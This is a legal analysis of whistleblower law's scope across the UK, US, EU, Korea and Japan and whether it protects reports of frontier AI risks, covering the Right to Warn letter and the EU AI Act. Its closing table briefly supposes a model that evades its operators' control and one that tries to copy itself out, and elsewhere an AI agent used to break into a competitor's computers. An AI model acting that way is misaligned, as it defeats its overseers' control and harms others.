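# Listed laws or public interest: what whistleblower protection covers, and whether it reaches frontier AI risks

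## What whistleblower law protects and how its scope is drawn

Whistleblower protection is the branch of employment law that forbids employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Legislatures have mostly written it after something has gone wrong. The UK Parliament passed the Public Interest Disclosure Act in 1998 after a run of scandals and disasters in which staff had often known of serious irregularities but kept quiet for fear of the consequences, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). In the United States, the collapse of Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Each law tends to cover reports about the kind of disaster that prompted it, so coverage is uneven.

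None of these laws protects every report a worker might make. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the worker, and the law's material scope is the range of subjects such a report may be about. Some legislatures define that scope by naming statutes, while others include dangers that no statute prohibits. The difference matters little for a report of embezzlement, which is a crime almost everywhere, but it can determine whether the law protects a worker who reports a lawful product because they believe it is likely to kill people.

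### The parts of a claim

To prove retaliation, a worker must show more than that they lost their job after speaking up. In the United States, the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal statutes. OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists four elements common to all of them: the worker engaged in an activity that the statute protects, the employer knew or suspected this, the employer took adverse action, and that action was connected to the protected activity. Under British and EU law, a court similarly needs to know who made the report, what it was about, who received it, what the employer then did, and why.

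The UK's *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects "workers", including agency staff and consultants who do the work personally. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* also protects shareholders, board members, volunteers, suppliers' staff, and people who have left the organisation or applied to join it.

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of recipient: the employer, a government body, and the public, often through the press. The conditions for protection get stricter from the first level to the last. A British worker who goes to a regulator must reasonably believe that the allegations are substantially true and that the matter falls within the regulator's remit, and neither condition applies to a report made to the employer. Under the EU directive, a worker may go straight to a public authority, but may generally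 go to the public only if the authority has failed to act in time or circumstances are exceptional, as in an emergency.

Retaliation covers more than dismissal. OSHA counts any action that would discourage a reasonable employee from protected activity, such as cutting their hours or blacklisting them. The directive lists fifteen forms of retaliation, including psychiatric or medical referrals.

Proving the employer's reason is often harder. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026) concerned an accountant who told her firm, on 8 June 2020, that the subcontractor reviewing her work was disqualified from acting as a company director and did not belong to the relevant professional body. The firm dismissed her three days later. Her dismissal claim failed because the report must be the principal reason for the dismissal, and the first tribunal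 had ample evidence that the principal reason was her performance and her quarrel with the subcontractor. For mistreatment short of dismissal, the report need only have had more than a trivial influence on the employer. The appeal tribunal sent that part of her case to a new tribunal because the first had mishandled the question of what she believed. The EU directive makes this easier for workers. Once a worker establishes a report and a detriment, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to prove otherwise.

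The report must also concern a subject the law covers, or the worker loses however blatant the retaliation. The 25 American federal statutes share a common form but protect reports on different subjects, such as railroad safety or food processing. The legal think tank LawAI notes in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that some federal whistleblower statutes cover only violations of federal law, while others extend to dangerous conditions that break no rule. A private-sector worker whose report falls outside every federal statute must look to state law for protection.

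### Four kinds of test

Wilson and colleagues distinguish American state laws that protect reports of illegal acts, as in California, from those that protect reports of serious and specific risks to public health or safety, as in New York. A comparison across countries needs more than these two types. A law confined to named statutes and a law that covers every statute both concern illegality, but the second protects many reports that the first does not. Danger and public interest also need separate categories, since a matter can be of great public concern without putting anyone at risk.

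| Test | What the report must be about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List test | A breach of a named statute, or of law in a named field | A cannery worker reports a breach of a food safety act that appears on the list |
| Any-breach test | A breach of any law, named or not | A clerk reports that a letting agency ignores a city ordinance on tenants' deposits |
| Danger test | Danger to people, whether or not anyone has broken a law | An engineer reports that a fairground ride meets every regulation and is still likely to throw its riders |
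| Public-interest test | A matter of public interest, as an extra condition or as a sufficient ground | A bookkeeper reports that a charity lawfully spends nine-tenths of its donations on fundraising |

The fairground engineer has no protection under either of the first two tests, because nothing illegal has happened. The bookkeeper can rely only on the fourth test, and only where the public interest is a sufficient ground. When a legislature regulates something new, an any-breach test covers it automatically, but a list usually has to be amended.

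Korea and Japan use a strict list test, with a schedule of named statutes. The EU also uses a list test, but the annex to its directive groups the listed acts by field, such as product safety, public health and data protection, and member states may extend protection beyond the list.

The UK fits no single row of the table. Section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* is itself a closed list, though the UK is often contrasted with the list countries. It lists kinds of wrongdoing rather than statutes. One is failure to comply with any legal obligation, which amounts to an any-breach test, and another is danger to the health or safety of any individual, which is a danger test. Since 2013 the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, which adds the fourth test as a further condition.

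A recent amendment shows that the list is closed. According to the UK government's factsheet *Employment Rights Act 2025*, workers who reported sexual harassment used to have to argue that it fell under an existing heading, such as danger to health and safety, until it became its own heading on 6 April 2026. As this workaround illustrates, a heading as broad as "health or safety" can cover problems it doesn't name, which a list of statutes cannot easily do.

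None of these four jurisdictions protects a disclosure solely because it is in the public interest. Courts in 44 US states recognize a "public policy exception" that restricts dismissals for disclosures in the public interest. But Wilson and colleagues report that, in practice, courts have required the worker to identify a specific statutory violation, which makes the exception much closer to an any-breach test than its name suggests.

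### Reasonable belief

Workers seldom see all of what they report, so a law that protected only accurate reports would deter most of them from reporting. Laws usually address this with a standard of reasonable belief, which protects a mistaken report if the worker had good grounds for it. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, define the standard by what a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed in equivalent circumstances.

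British courts first establish what the worker believed, and then whether that belief was reasonable for someone in the worker's position. In the accountant's case, the first tribunal took neither step properly. It rejected her disclosure because it found no proof that an offence or breach had occurred. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was an error of law. It also separated belief from motive, since a worker may want to discredit a colleague and still genuinely believe that the public ought to know. But the worker needs objective grounds for the belief, and Lewis Silkin warns that an unsubstantiated rumour is not enough.

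A worker who makes a report can be wrong in two ways, and the easier case is a mistake of fact. Lewis Silkin gives the example of a worker who reports a colleague for stealing the employer's money when the colleague had permission to take it. The report can still be protected even though no theft took place.

English tribunals once did not protect workers who were mistaken about the law, meaning that they had the facts right but were wrong about whether those facts amounted to a breach. In *Kraus v Penna*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal reasoned that the relevant belief concerned only facts, so a worker was not protected for reasonably believing in a legal obligation that did not exist.

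The Court of Appeal considered that reasoning in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). Babula, an American lecturer, learned from his students that his predecessor had separated the Muslims in the class from the rest and told the Muslim students he wished for a September 11 attack in London. Babula reported this to the CIA and the FBI, believing among other things that the man had committed the offence of inciting racial hatred. The tribunal chairman decided that the remarks could at worst have incited religious hatred, which was not then a crime, and believed he was bound by *Kraus* to reject the claim. The Court of Appeal disagreed. In a passage that Mondaq reproduces, Lord Justice Wall held that a belief is not unreasonable merely because it turns out to be wrong or because the conduct is not an offence in law.

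The European Union's directive reaches a similar result through express wording. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the directive's scope, and the recitals add that an honest mistake does not forfeit protection. A worker can therefore be wrong about whether a breach falls within the listed fields and still be protected.

Under a list test or an any-breach test, this standard protects some people who mistakenly believe they are reporting a breach, such as Babula, who thought he was reporting a crime. It does not help someone who reports a danger while accepting that no law forbids it. That person must rely on a danger test or a public-interest test.

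### Frontier AI and the Right to Warn letter

Employees of AI companies have found themselves in that position. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Most of the companies that develop these models have their headquarters in California. Their staff can learn what a model can do, and how well its safeguards work, before any regulator does, and perhaps before any legislature has made a rule on the subject. Ganz and Koch point out that nobody can report a violation of a law that doesn't exist.

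LawAI gives the example of a company whose internal tests show that its model, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, is extremely effective at helping someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports that any law or regulation was broken. Unless the release broke one, the company could fire the employee without violating that section.

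The problem became public on 4 June 2024, when Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It had thirteen signatories. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and TIME identified the other two as current and former staff of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind, was still employed at either company. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

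Much of the letter was about secrecy. Daniel Kokotajlo had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. The signatories demanded four commitments from AI companies, not legislation. But they also objected to the material scope of ordinary whistleblower protections, which they called insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Those risks ranged from entrenched inequality and misinformation to loss of control over autonomous AI systems, possibly resulting in human extinction.

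This was largely right about California law in June 2024, but even then it was too broad as a general statement about whistleblower law. New York already protected reports of danger. So did the UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and where the statutory list had included danger to health or safety since 1999.

The other half of the claim, that the risks were unregulated, is now partly out of date. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain reports of catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models and extends the whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Some warnings that concerned no illegality in 2024 would now allege a breach of law, so the signatories' complaint has to be reassessed for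 those cases. But in August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues, arguing for a federal danger test, still described many of the most serious frontier AI risks as not yet illegal.

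## Breach of a listed law: Korea and Japan

In Korea and Japan, whistleblowers must connect their report to a statute on an official list to be protected. Korea's list dates from 2011, when the National Assembly passed the Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act. A 2001 law already protected people who reported corruption in public bodies, but those who reported pollution or unsafe food had no comparable protection. *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023), an article-by-article commentary by Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission (ACRC), describes two examples of what could happen to them. In one, a civilian employee of the US Army revealed that its base in Seoul had discharged formaldehyde into the Han River. The commander apologised, but the army refused to renew the employee's contract. In the other, someone told the food regulator about a firm that passed off Chinese sesame oil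 as Korean. A person connected with the firm learned the informant's identity during the trial and filed a criminal complaint against the informant for false accusation.

### Korea's two requirements

The Act protects anyone, employee or not, who reports a "public interest violation". To count as one, conduct must harm public health, public safety, the environment, consumers, fair competition or an equivalent public interest, and a listed law must make it subject to a criminal penalty or an administrative sanction.

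Under a presidential decree, administrative sanctions include the loss or suspension of a licence, orders to correct a violation or close a facility, and fines and surcharges. A breach can therefore count even if it is not a crime. A breach that has not yet happened can also count if there is reason to fear that it will, which matters to a worker who wants to stop something before it does any damage.

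In June 2019 the Seoul Administrative Court applied the test to a report by the manager of a centre, who had told the local district office about the alleged abuse of an elderly person. The foundation responsible for the centre then ended the manager's contract. The court found that the alleged abuse fell under the welfare law for older people, number 53 on the list at the time, and held that the report qualified even though the manager and the alleged abuser had quarrelled.

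A report must meet both requirements. For example, a company that files paperwork with an agency after the deadline may have broken a listed law, but the commission doesn't regard lateness alone as harm to any of the protected interests.

Reports of workplace bullying can fail for the opposite reason. Bullying can plainly damage the victim's health, and the Labor Standards Act, which has been on the list since 2021, prohibits it. But that law provides a fine only where the bully is the employer. A report of bullying by a colleague, or by a supervisor who is not legally the employer, is not a public interest report because that breach carries no sanction.

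The commission has no procedure for certifying reports. A report either qualifies or doesn't when someone makes it, so reporters have to judge for themselves whether a listed law provides a sanction for what they have seen. The commission justifies the strict definition partly by saying that a statute with criminal penalties needs to be clear.

### From 180 laws to 497

The Korean list has almost tripled in length since 2011.

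| Date | Laws on the list | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 180 | The Act named 11 laws and a presidential decree named 169 |
| January 2016 | 279 | The legislature added 100 laws and merged two |
| May 2018 | 284 | Five more laws joined, on subjects such as defence procurement and fair hiring |
| November 2020 | 467 | The largest expansion brought in 182 new laws |
| April 2021 | 471 | The Labor Standards Act and three education laws joined |
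| November 2025 | 497 | ACRC gave this total in a presentation |

The last figure comes from ACRC's *Whistleblower Protection Practice in the Republic of Korea* (2025), which gives the number without naming the laws.

The 2018 amendment also widened the harm requirement. Until then the Act recognised only five public interests, and the commission acknowledges that these could not cover new kinds of harm. The legislature added "equivalent" public interests as a sixth category but kept the list of laws closed. A report about a new kind of harm can now meet the harm requirement, but it still does not qualify for protection until a listed law provides a sanction for the conduct.

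Under the sixth category, Korea protects a person who reports that an employer did not tell job applicants how to get their documents back, because the fair hiring law is on the list and sets a fine of up to 3 million won for that omission. But the Act does not protect a person who reports a hazard, even a lethal one, if no listed law provides a sanction for it.

The 2020 expansion followed the "Nth Room" case, in which the operators of Telegram chat rooms blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos and sold access to the videos. Their conduct was already a serious crime, but Korea's main statute on sexual violence was not on the list, so the Act did not cover reports of offences under that statute unless another listed law covered the same conduct. The cabinet approved a revised Act in May 2020, as Moon reported in *'n번방' Public Reporting Enabled* for the newspaper Asia Economy.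 The revision added the sexual violence statute, along with laws on child abuse and military service, and took effect that November.

The Nth Room case suggests that a list of laws can omit some of those that matter most. The Korean legislature had made the conduct a crime and had created a system to protect people who report wrongdoing, but for nine years it did not add the relevant law to the system's list. A legislature can close such a gap only after someone notices it, which in this case took a national scandal.

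### Japan's "reportable fact"

Japan's law covers fewer people than Korea's. Japanese Law Translation's *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004), an English version of the statute as amended in 2025, limits protection to people with a working relationship to the business: employees, agency workers, freelancers, contractors' staff and company officers. It also protects former employees who report within a year of leaving.

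The report must concern a "reportable fact", which can take three forms. The first is a crime under a listed law, and the second is conduct punishable under a listed law by a civil fine, which is a non-criminal financial penalty. The third is conduct that entitles an authority to issue an order under a listed law, if disobeying that order would be a crime or punishable by a civil fine. If the authority must make a recommendation before issuing the order, conduct that would justify the recommendation also counts.

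This definition applies to the Whistleblower Protection Act itself. Under the Act, a business with more than 300 employees must appoint someone to handle internal reports. If it doesn't, the Consumer Affairs Agency, which exercises the Prime Minister's powers under the Act, can recommend that it do so and can then order it to comply. Disobeying the order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to 300,000 yen. An employee who reports that the company has appointed nobody is therefore disclosing a reportable fact, even before the company has committed a crime or any official has contacted it.

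The same business must also set up a system for responding to internal reports. The agency can make a recommendation about this duty and publicise the business's refusal to follow it, but it cannot issue an order. An employee who reports that the business has no such system is not reporting a reportable fact, because no step the agency can take leads to a penalty for the failure.

Korea's test is wider than Japan's in that the Korean decree counts a corrective order as a sanction in itself, while Japan looks at what would happen to a company that disobeyed the order. Korea's test is also narrower, because each report must meet a separate harm requirement that Japan does not have. The Japanese government decides which laws protect citizens' interests when it draws up the list, and any crime or finable breach under those laws then appears to qualify. Under the wording of the Act, a missed filing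 deadline that carries a civil fine would be a reportable fact in Japan, but Korea's commission would reject the same report.

Under the Japanese Act, danger to life affects only where a worker may take a report. An employee who goes to an outsider such as a journalist must reasonably believe that a reportable fact exists or is imminent, and must also meet one of six further conditions. One of these is a reasonable belief that someone has suffered physical harm or is in imminent danger of it. Company officers can go to a regulator without first trying to correct the problem themselves if they reasonably believe that such a danger exists. In both situations the danger cannot replace the reportable fact, so a worker who foresees many deaths but can point to no breach of a listed law has not met the basic condition for protection.

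The table at the end of Japan's Act names only seven laws, beginning with the Penal Code and the Food Sanitation Act, and a cabinet order names the rest. The government can therefore extend the list without going back to parliament. Korea's full list is now in the annex to its own Act, and the legislature has expanded it through amendments. Japan had 476 listed laws in November 2021, according to the Korean commission. 奈良県's *通報対象となる法律一覧(509本)* (2026), a complete list from Nara Prefecture, lists 509 as of 1 June 2026. They cover subjects ranging from nuclear reactors and human cloning to hot springs, golf club memberships and beekeeping.

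Including the Penal Code matters a great deal in practice because it covers much ordinary crime in every industry. With that code and more than 500 other statutes on the list, Japan comes close to an any-breach test for conduct that already carries a penalty. The list does not cover conduct that carries no penalty, or breaches of statutes the cabinet has not added.

### What changed in December 2026

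Amendments that took effect on 1 December 2026 make Japan's law tougher on employers. A person who dismisses or disciplines a worker for a protected report now faces up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen, and the company faces a fine of up to 30 million yen. If the dismissal or discipline comes within a year of the report, the court presumes that the report was the reason. The Japanese news report *改正公益通報者保護法、12月1日施行* (日本時事新聞, 2026) also says that the amendments extend protection to freelancers and ban employers from obstructing reports or trying to find out who made them.

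All of these changes keep the list approach and depend on it. For example, the amended Act forbids a business to ask a worker, without just cause, to agree not to engage in "whistleblowing", and makes any such agreement void. But the Act defines whistleblowing as reporting a reportable fact, so the ban does not cover a confidentiality agreement that stops an engineer from discussing a danger that breaches no listed law. The *Right to Warn* letter objected both to secrecy agreements and to the law's focus on illegality. Japan's ban addresses the first objection only for reports about breaches of listed laws.

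The new penalties slightly widen the scope of protection. The definition of a reportable fact includes crimes under the Whistleblower Protection Act itself, so dismissing someone for a protected report is now a reportable fact. A colleague who reports the dismissal can also claim protection, even if they know little about the original complaint.

Japan's parliament also kept the list approach when it amended the Act in 2020. The 2025 amending law requires the government to review the Act about three years after the latest changes take effect, so the next scheduled review is due around the end of 2029.

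### Where the two AI statutes stand

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop AI or use it in their business, and regulates high-impact, generative and high-performance systems, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026). The text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) has separate articles on transparency, safety and the responsibilities of companies that operate high-impact AI, and others on official investigations, criminal penalties and administrative fines.

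A breach of these duties is a public interest violation only if the AI Basic Act appears in the annex to the whistleblower statute. The definition does not cover new regulatory laws automatically. ACRC's total of 497 laws does not show whether the Act is included, because the commission published only the number, two months before the Act took effect. An employee who wanted to rely on the Act would have to check the annex as it stood on the day of the report.

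If the AI Basic Act is in the annex, an employee who reported that a company had ignored its safety duty under Article 32 would still need to show that the breach could lead to a penalty, a fine or another sanction that the decree recognises. The bullying example shows that a breach can fall outside the whistleblower law even when the statute is listed and clearly prohibits the conduct.

Shin & Kim mention both corrective orders and fines in connection with the AI Basic Act, and the decree is broad enough to cover both. A breach of the safety duty would therefore qualify if the government can order the company to correct it, even if the breach carries no fine. The Act also has an article on ethical principles for AI. A report that a company had departed from those principles would not qualify unless some sanction backed them, however serious the consequences.

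Japan's position is clearer, because the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in 2025, is not among the 509 laws on the June 2026 list. The list includes another 2025 statute, on the disposal of stolen metal, so the Act's recent date does not fully explain its absence. Its promotional purpose does not rule it out either, since the list includes laws promoting poultry farming and beekeeping.

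Adding the AI Promotion Act to the list would accomplish little unless the Act also carried penalties. In Japan, a breach of a listed law is a reportable fact only if it is a crime, carries a civil fine, or can lead to either through an official order. A statute that only sets policy goals, asks companies to cooperate and lets officials give advice creates no reportable facts. Even under the Whistleblower Protection Act, a breach of the binding duty to set up a system for internal reports is not a reportable fact, although the agency can publicise a company's refusal to comply.

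The same reasoning applies to any light-touch AI law in a country with this kind of test. A government that wants to encourage AI may have good reasons to prefer guidance to penalties. But this choice also means, perhaps unintentionally, that the whistleblower law will not protect employees who report a company for disregarding the guidance, unless they can show that the same conduct breached some other law.

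### Other laws that could cover an AI report

Several laws on Japan's list could apply to frontier AI risks. They include the law against unauthorised computer access, the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Industrial Safety and Health Act, the law that implements the ban on biological weapons, and laws on personal data, foreign trade and chemical weapons. An employee who learned that their company was using an AI agent to break into a competitor's computers could clearly cite the law on unauthorised access, even though the agent carried out the intrusion.

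Most of these laws cover what someone does, but many warnings about frontier AI are about what a model would enable someone to do. The biological weapons law, for example, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. A company that releases a model capable of helping with that work may not have done any of these things. An employee who reported the release would need a further argument, such as that the company was knowingly assisting a particular user.

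Workplace safety law appears on both lists. In Korea, ACRC gives the example of a factory that hides a worker's broken bone from the labour ministry to preserve its accident-free record, which is a crime under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. It also describes a real case in which an employee helped conceal an injury in this way and then reported it. The courts fined the employee 1 million won, then reduced this to a suspended fine of 500,000 won after ACRC intervened. Laws of this kind protect people at work, so they would cover an electrician's injury in a data centre far more readily than harm a model might do to people outside the workplace.

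Korea's consumer law may be more useful. Under the Framework Act on Consumers, a business that discovers a serious defect in something it has supplied must report it to the government if the defect harms, or may harm, consumers' lives, health or property. Failing to report carries a fine of up to 30 million won, and the commission uses this breach as an example of a public interest violation. The duty brings an element of the danger test into a list system, because the breach is the failure to report the danger, and the product itself need not break any rule.

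This could cover some reports about AI. An employee who knew that a fault in a consumer chatbot led it to give dangerous medical advice, and that the company had kept this from the authorities, would have a plausible argument for protection. The duty would be harder to apply to a model that is dangerous because it is so capable. A system that gives expert help with chemistry to everyone, including people planning a poisoning, may have no defect in the ordinary sense. Some of the most serious concerns about frontier AI also involve models that the company uses only internally, which have not reached consumers.

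### Mistakes about the list

Few engineers know which of some 500 statutes apply to their employer, so the law's treatment of mistaken reports matters. Korean law excludes reporters who knew or could have known that their report was false. In a separate judgment of June 2019, the Seoul Administrative Court held that a report can qualify for protection if, at the time, an ordinary person looking at the matter objectively could reasonably have inferred that the conduct might be a public interest violation. The protection remains even if an investigation later finds no violation.

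The court added that this reasoning assumes the reported facts are accurate and does not protect people who knowingly report falsehoods. The ruling therefore most helps people who have the facts right but the law wrong. This is nearly the opposite of the old English position in *Kraus*, under which tribunals excused mistakes of fact but not of law.

The ruling should help an AI employee who is mistaken about whether a listed law covers the conduct. Someone who reasonably thought that a model's behaviour was a "serious defect" under the consumer law could keep their protection even if the government later disagreed. The ruling is less likely to help someone who wrongly believed that the AI Basic Act was on the list. The list is public, so a court could say that an ordinary person would have checked it. But a court might also think it unreasonable to expect that of someone with no legal training,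 particularly when the missing law is the country's main law on AI safety.

In Japan the standard depends on who receives the report. The Act requires only that a worker reporting to the employer "considers" that a reportable fact has occurred or is about to occur. A worker reporting to a regulator needs reasonable grounds for that belief, or must submit a written statement giving their name and address, the details, and their reasons for thinking that a violation has occurred and that the authorities should act. A worker who goes to the press or another outsider always needs reasonable grounds.

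This wording does not distinguish mistakes of fact from mistakes of law, so a worker who wrongly thinks a listed law applies can reasonably argue for protection, especially when reporting internally. An employer could plausibly reply that the Act defines whistleblowing as a report of a reportable fact, and that a complaint describing nothing punishable does not meet that definition, even if it is true.

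On the reading that favours workers, protection depends on how much the worker knows about the law. An engineer who sincerely believes that an unsafe release is a crime under a listed statute can report it to their manager with some confidence of being protected. A colleague who has the same evidence, but has checked all 509 laws and found none that applies, can't claim that belief, so the Act wouldn't protect them for giving the same warning.

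## Breach in a listed field of law: the EU directive and the AI Act

Like Japan, the European Union protects only reports connected to listed laws, but an AI engineer is more likely to find a relevant law in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to deal with large-scale risks but does not name every such risk, so a report about a danger that legislators never considered can qualify as a report of a breach. This depends largely on whether the model is on the European market.

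### Ten fields and an annex

The European Union's directive covers breaches in ten fields: public procurement, financial services, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food safety and animal welfare, public health, consumer protection, and data protection and network security. Within these fields, a breach counts only if it falls under an act listed in the annex, so even a worker who reports a threat to public health must connect it to a listed act. Article 2 also covers breaches that harm the EU's finances and breaches of its internal market rules, such as those on competition and state aid.

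In a note on the final compromise, the Council of the European Union (2019) described the annex as exhaustive. Negotiators left out workers' rights, for example, and only asked the Commission to consider adding them later. According to the directive's recitals, the EU chose areas where enforcement needed strengthening, where too few insiders came forward, and where breaches could do serious harm. These criteria would be hard for a new technology to meet because it has no enforcement record.

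The annex needs less upkeep than Korea's list. If the EU amends or replaces a listed act, the directive automatically refers to the new version, and it also covers measures that implement a listed act. But legislators still have to add entirely new statutes to the annex, as they did with the Digital Markets Act in 2022.

The directive sets a minimum, and some member states also protect reports that allege no breach. Workers bring claims under the national laws that implement the directive, which vary in quality. Koivula and Koch mention a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several of these laws, including in their material scope, in a guide on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website.

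### What counts as a breach

The directive defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or defeats the object or purpose of the rules in the listed acts and fields. Unlike in Korea, a breach does not have to carry a sanction.

The part about defeating a rule's purpose comes from the EU Court of Justice's case law on abusive practices, meaning conduct that looks lawful but frustrates the law's aim. For example, a company might divide the training of one model between two subsidiaries so that neither appears to pass the computing threshold for the AI Act's strictest duties. Even if the Act's wording allowed this, an employee could report it as an attempt to defeat the Act's purpose. The employee would still need to identify a rule whose purpose the company was defeating, so this part doesn't cover dangers that no rule addresses.

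A breach that has not happened yet counts if it is "very likely to occur". This is stricter than the Korean test, which requires only reason to fear a violation. An employee who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the company will skip a required safety test probably can't meet the directive's standard. That standard applies to the likelihood of the breach, so the harm itself may be improbable. If the law requires a company to guard against a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and the company does nothing, the breach has already occurred.

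The reasonable-belief standard in Article 6 covers reasonable mistakes about whether a breach falls within the directive's scope. The recitals extend it to conduct that the worker reasonably but wrongly considers a breach, and to reasonable suspicions without positive proof, but not to unsubstantiated rumours. An engineer who miscalculates a model's training compute, and so reports a breach of duties that don't apply to it, could therefore keep their protection if the mistake was reasonable.

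As in Japan, danger affects only whom a worker may report to. A reasonable belief that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger can justify going straight to the public, but the danger must come from a breach.

### Article 87 and its start date

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. It covers the whole Act, from the ban on certain manipulative systems to the duties of model developers. In practice, this has the same effect as adding the Act to the directive's annex.

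The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. It left Article 87 and the duties in Article 55 unchanged, as the law firm Osborne Clarke shows in a marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation also kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, when Article 87 took effect.

The amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in critical infrastructure, to December 2027 or August 2028. A company cannot breach these requirements until they apply, so an employee who reports before then that such a system falls short of them will usually need to rely on another law.

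The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before Article 87. During that year, employees who reported a breach of the Act had no assured protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* recounts that the Commission warned potential whistleblowers about this. Some reports could still qualify for protection under the older rules on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

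The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports AI insiders, went further in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), arguing that the directive already covered the whole AI Act because the Act is a product safety law. This is hard to reconcile with a list test, because the directive identifies product safety laws through the annexes to another regulation, and the AI Act did not amend those annexes to include itself. The disagreement now matters only for reports made before August 2026.

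National law could still cause problems. Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, but the directive it refers to takes effect through national statutes. Koivula and Koch, writing before the start date, warned that some countries might be slow to update theirs. If a national statute still named only the older EU laws, an employer could argue that it did not cover a report of an AI Act breach. The worker would have a strong reply, since Article 87 requires member states to protect such reports, but might have to go to court to make it.

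### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025, while that gap in protection still existed. The tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The time limit for feedback is three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim.

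The Commission has varied its description of what it wants people to report. At the launch it asked for information about possible breaches of the AI Act and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted by AIWI. Its current page refers to "harmful practices or other violations", where "other" suggests that the harmful practices must also be violations. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reads the invitation more broadly, listing "harmful practices or suspected infringements" as alternatives in its *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*.

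The directive protects a narrower set of reports than the launch invitation covered. Under Article 6, a report to an EU body gets the same protection as one to a national authority, but it must concern a breach within the directive's scope. An employee might tell the AI Office that a chatbot is making teenagers dependent on it, while accepting that the company has broken no rule. That employee has responded to an official invitation, but the directive doesn't stop the company from dismissing them for it. An employee unsure of the law would have a better case, because the invitation might have given them reasonable grounds to think such reports were in scope.

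Warnings about dangers that involve no breach would be useful to the AI Office, because it can investigate a danger without suspecting a breach. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to evaluate a model to study systemic risks. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the Office to a concrete risk, whether or not the company has broken a rule. The company's staff may know more than the panel, but they are protected only if they report a breach.

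Anonymity partly makes up for the lack of protection when a report does not qualify. AIWI notes that the Office can still assess the concern and reply. But anonymity helps only while the employer cannot work out who sent the report, and sometimes only a few people have seen a particular test result.

### What Article 55 requires

The strictest duties apply to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the AI Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the large-scale harms at issue: threats to fundamental rights, manipulation of people, cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, and incidents involving chemical, biological,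 radiological or nuclear materials.

Article 55 sets out four duties briefly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in detail how a company can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter. The table shows the four duties alongside METR's account of the Code, with invented examples of reports that would allege a breach.

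| Duty under Article 55 | Some of the detail in the Code | A report that would allege a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Testers need adequate staff, computing power and access, with at least 20 business days recommended | Managers gave the testers two days and recorded the evaluation as complete |
| Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level | The company must explain to the AI Office, before release, why the remaining risks are acceptable | The explanation left out a test in which the model evaded its operators' control |
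| Track, document and report serious incidents | Deadlines range from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health | The company linked a death to its model and told nobody |
| Provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Defences must address outside attackers, insiders, and a model that tries to copy itself out | Former contractors can still download the model |

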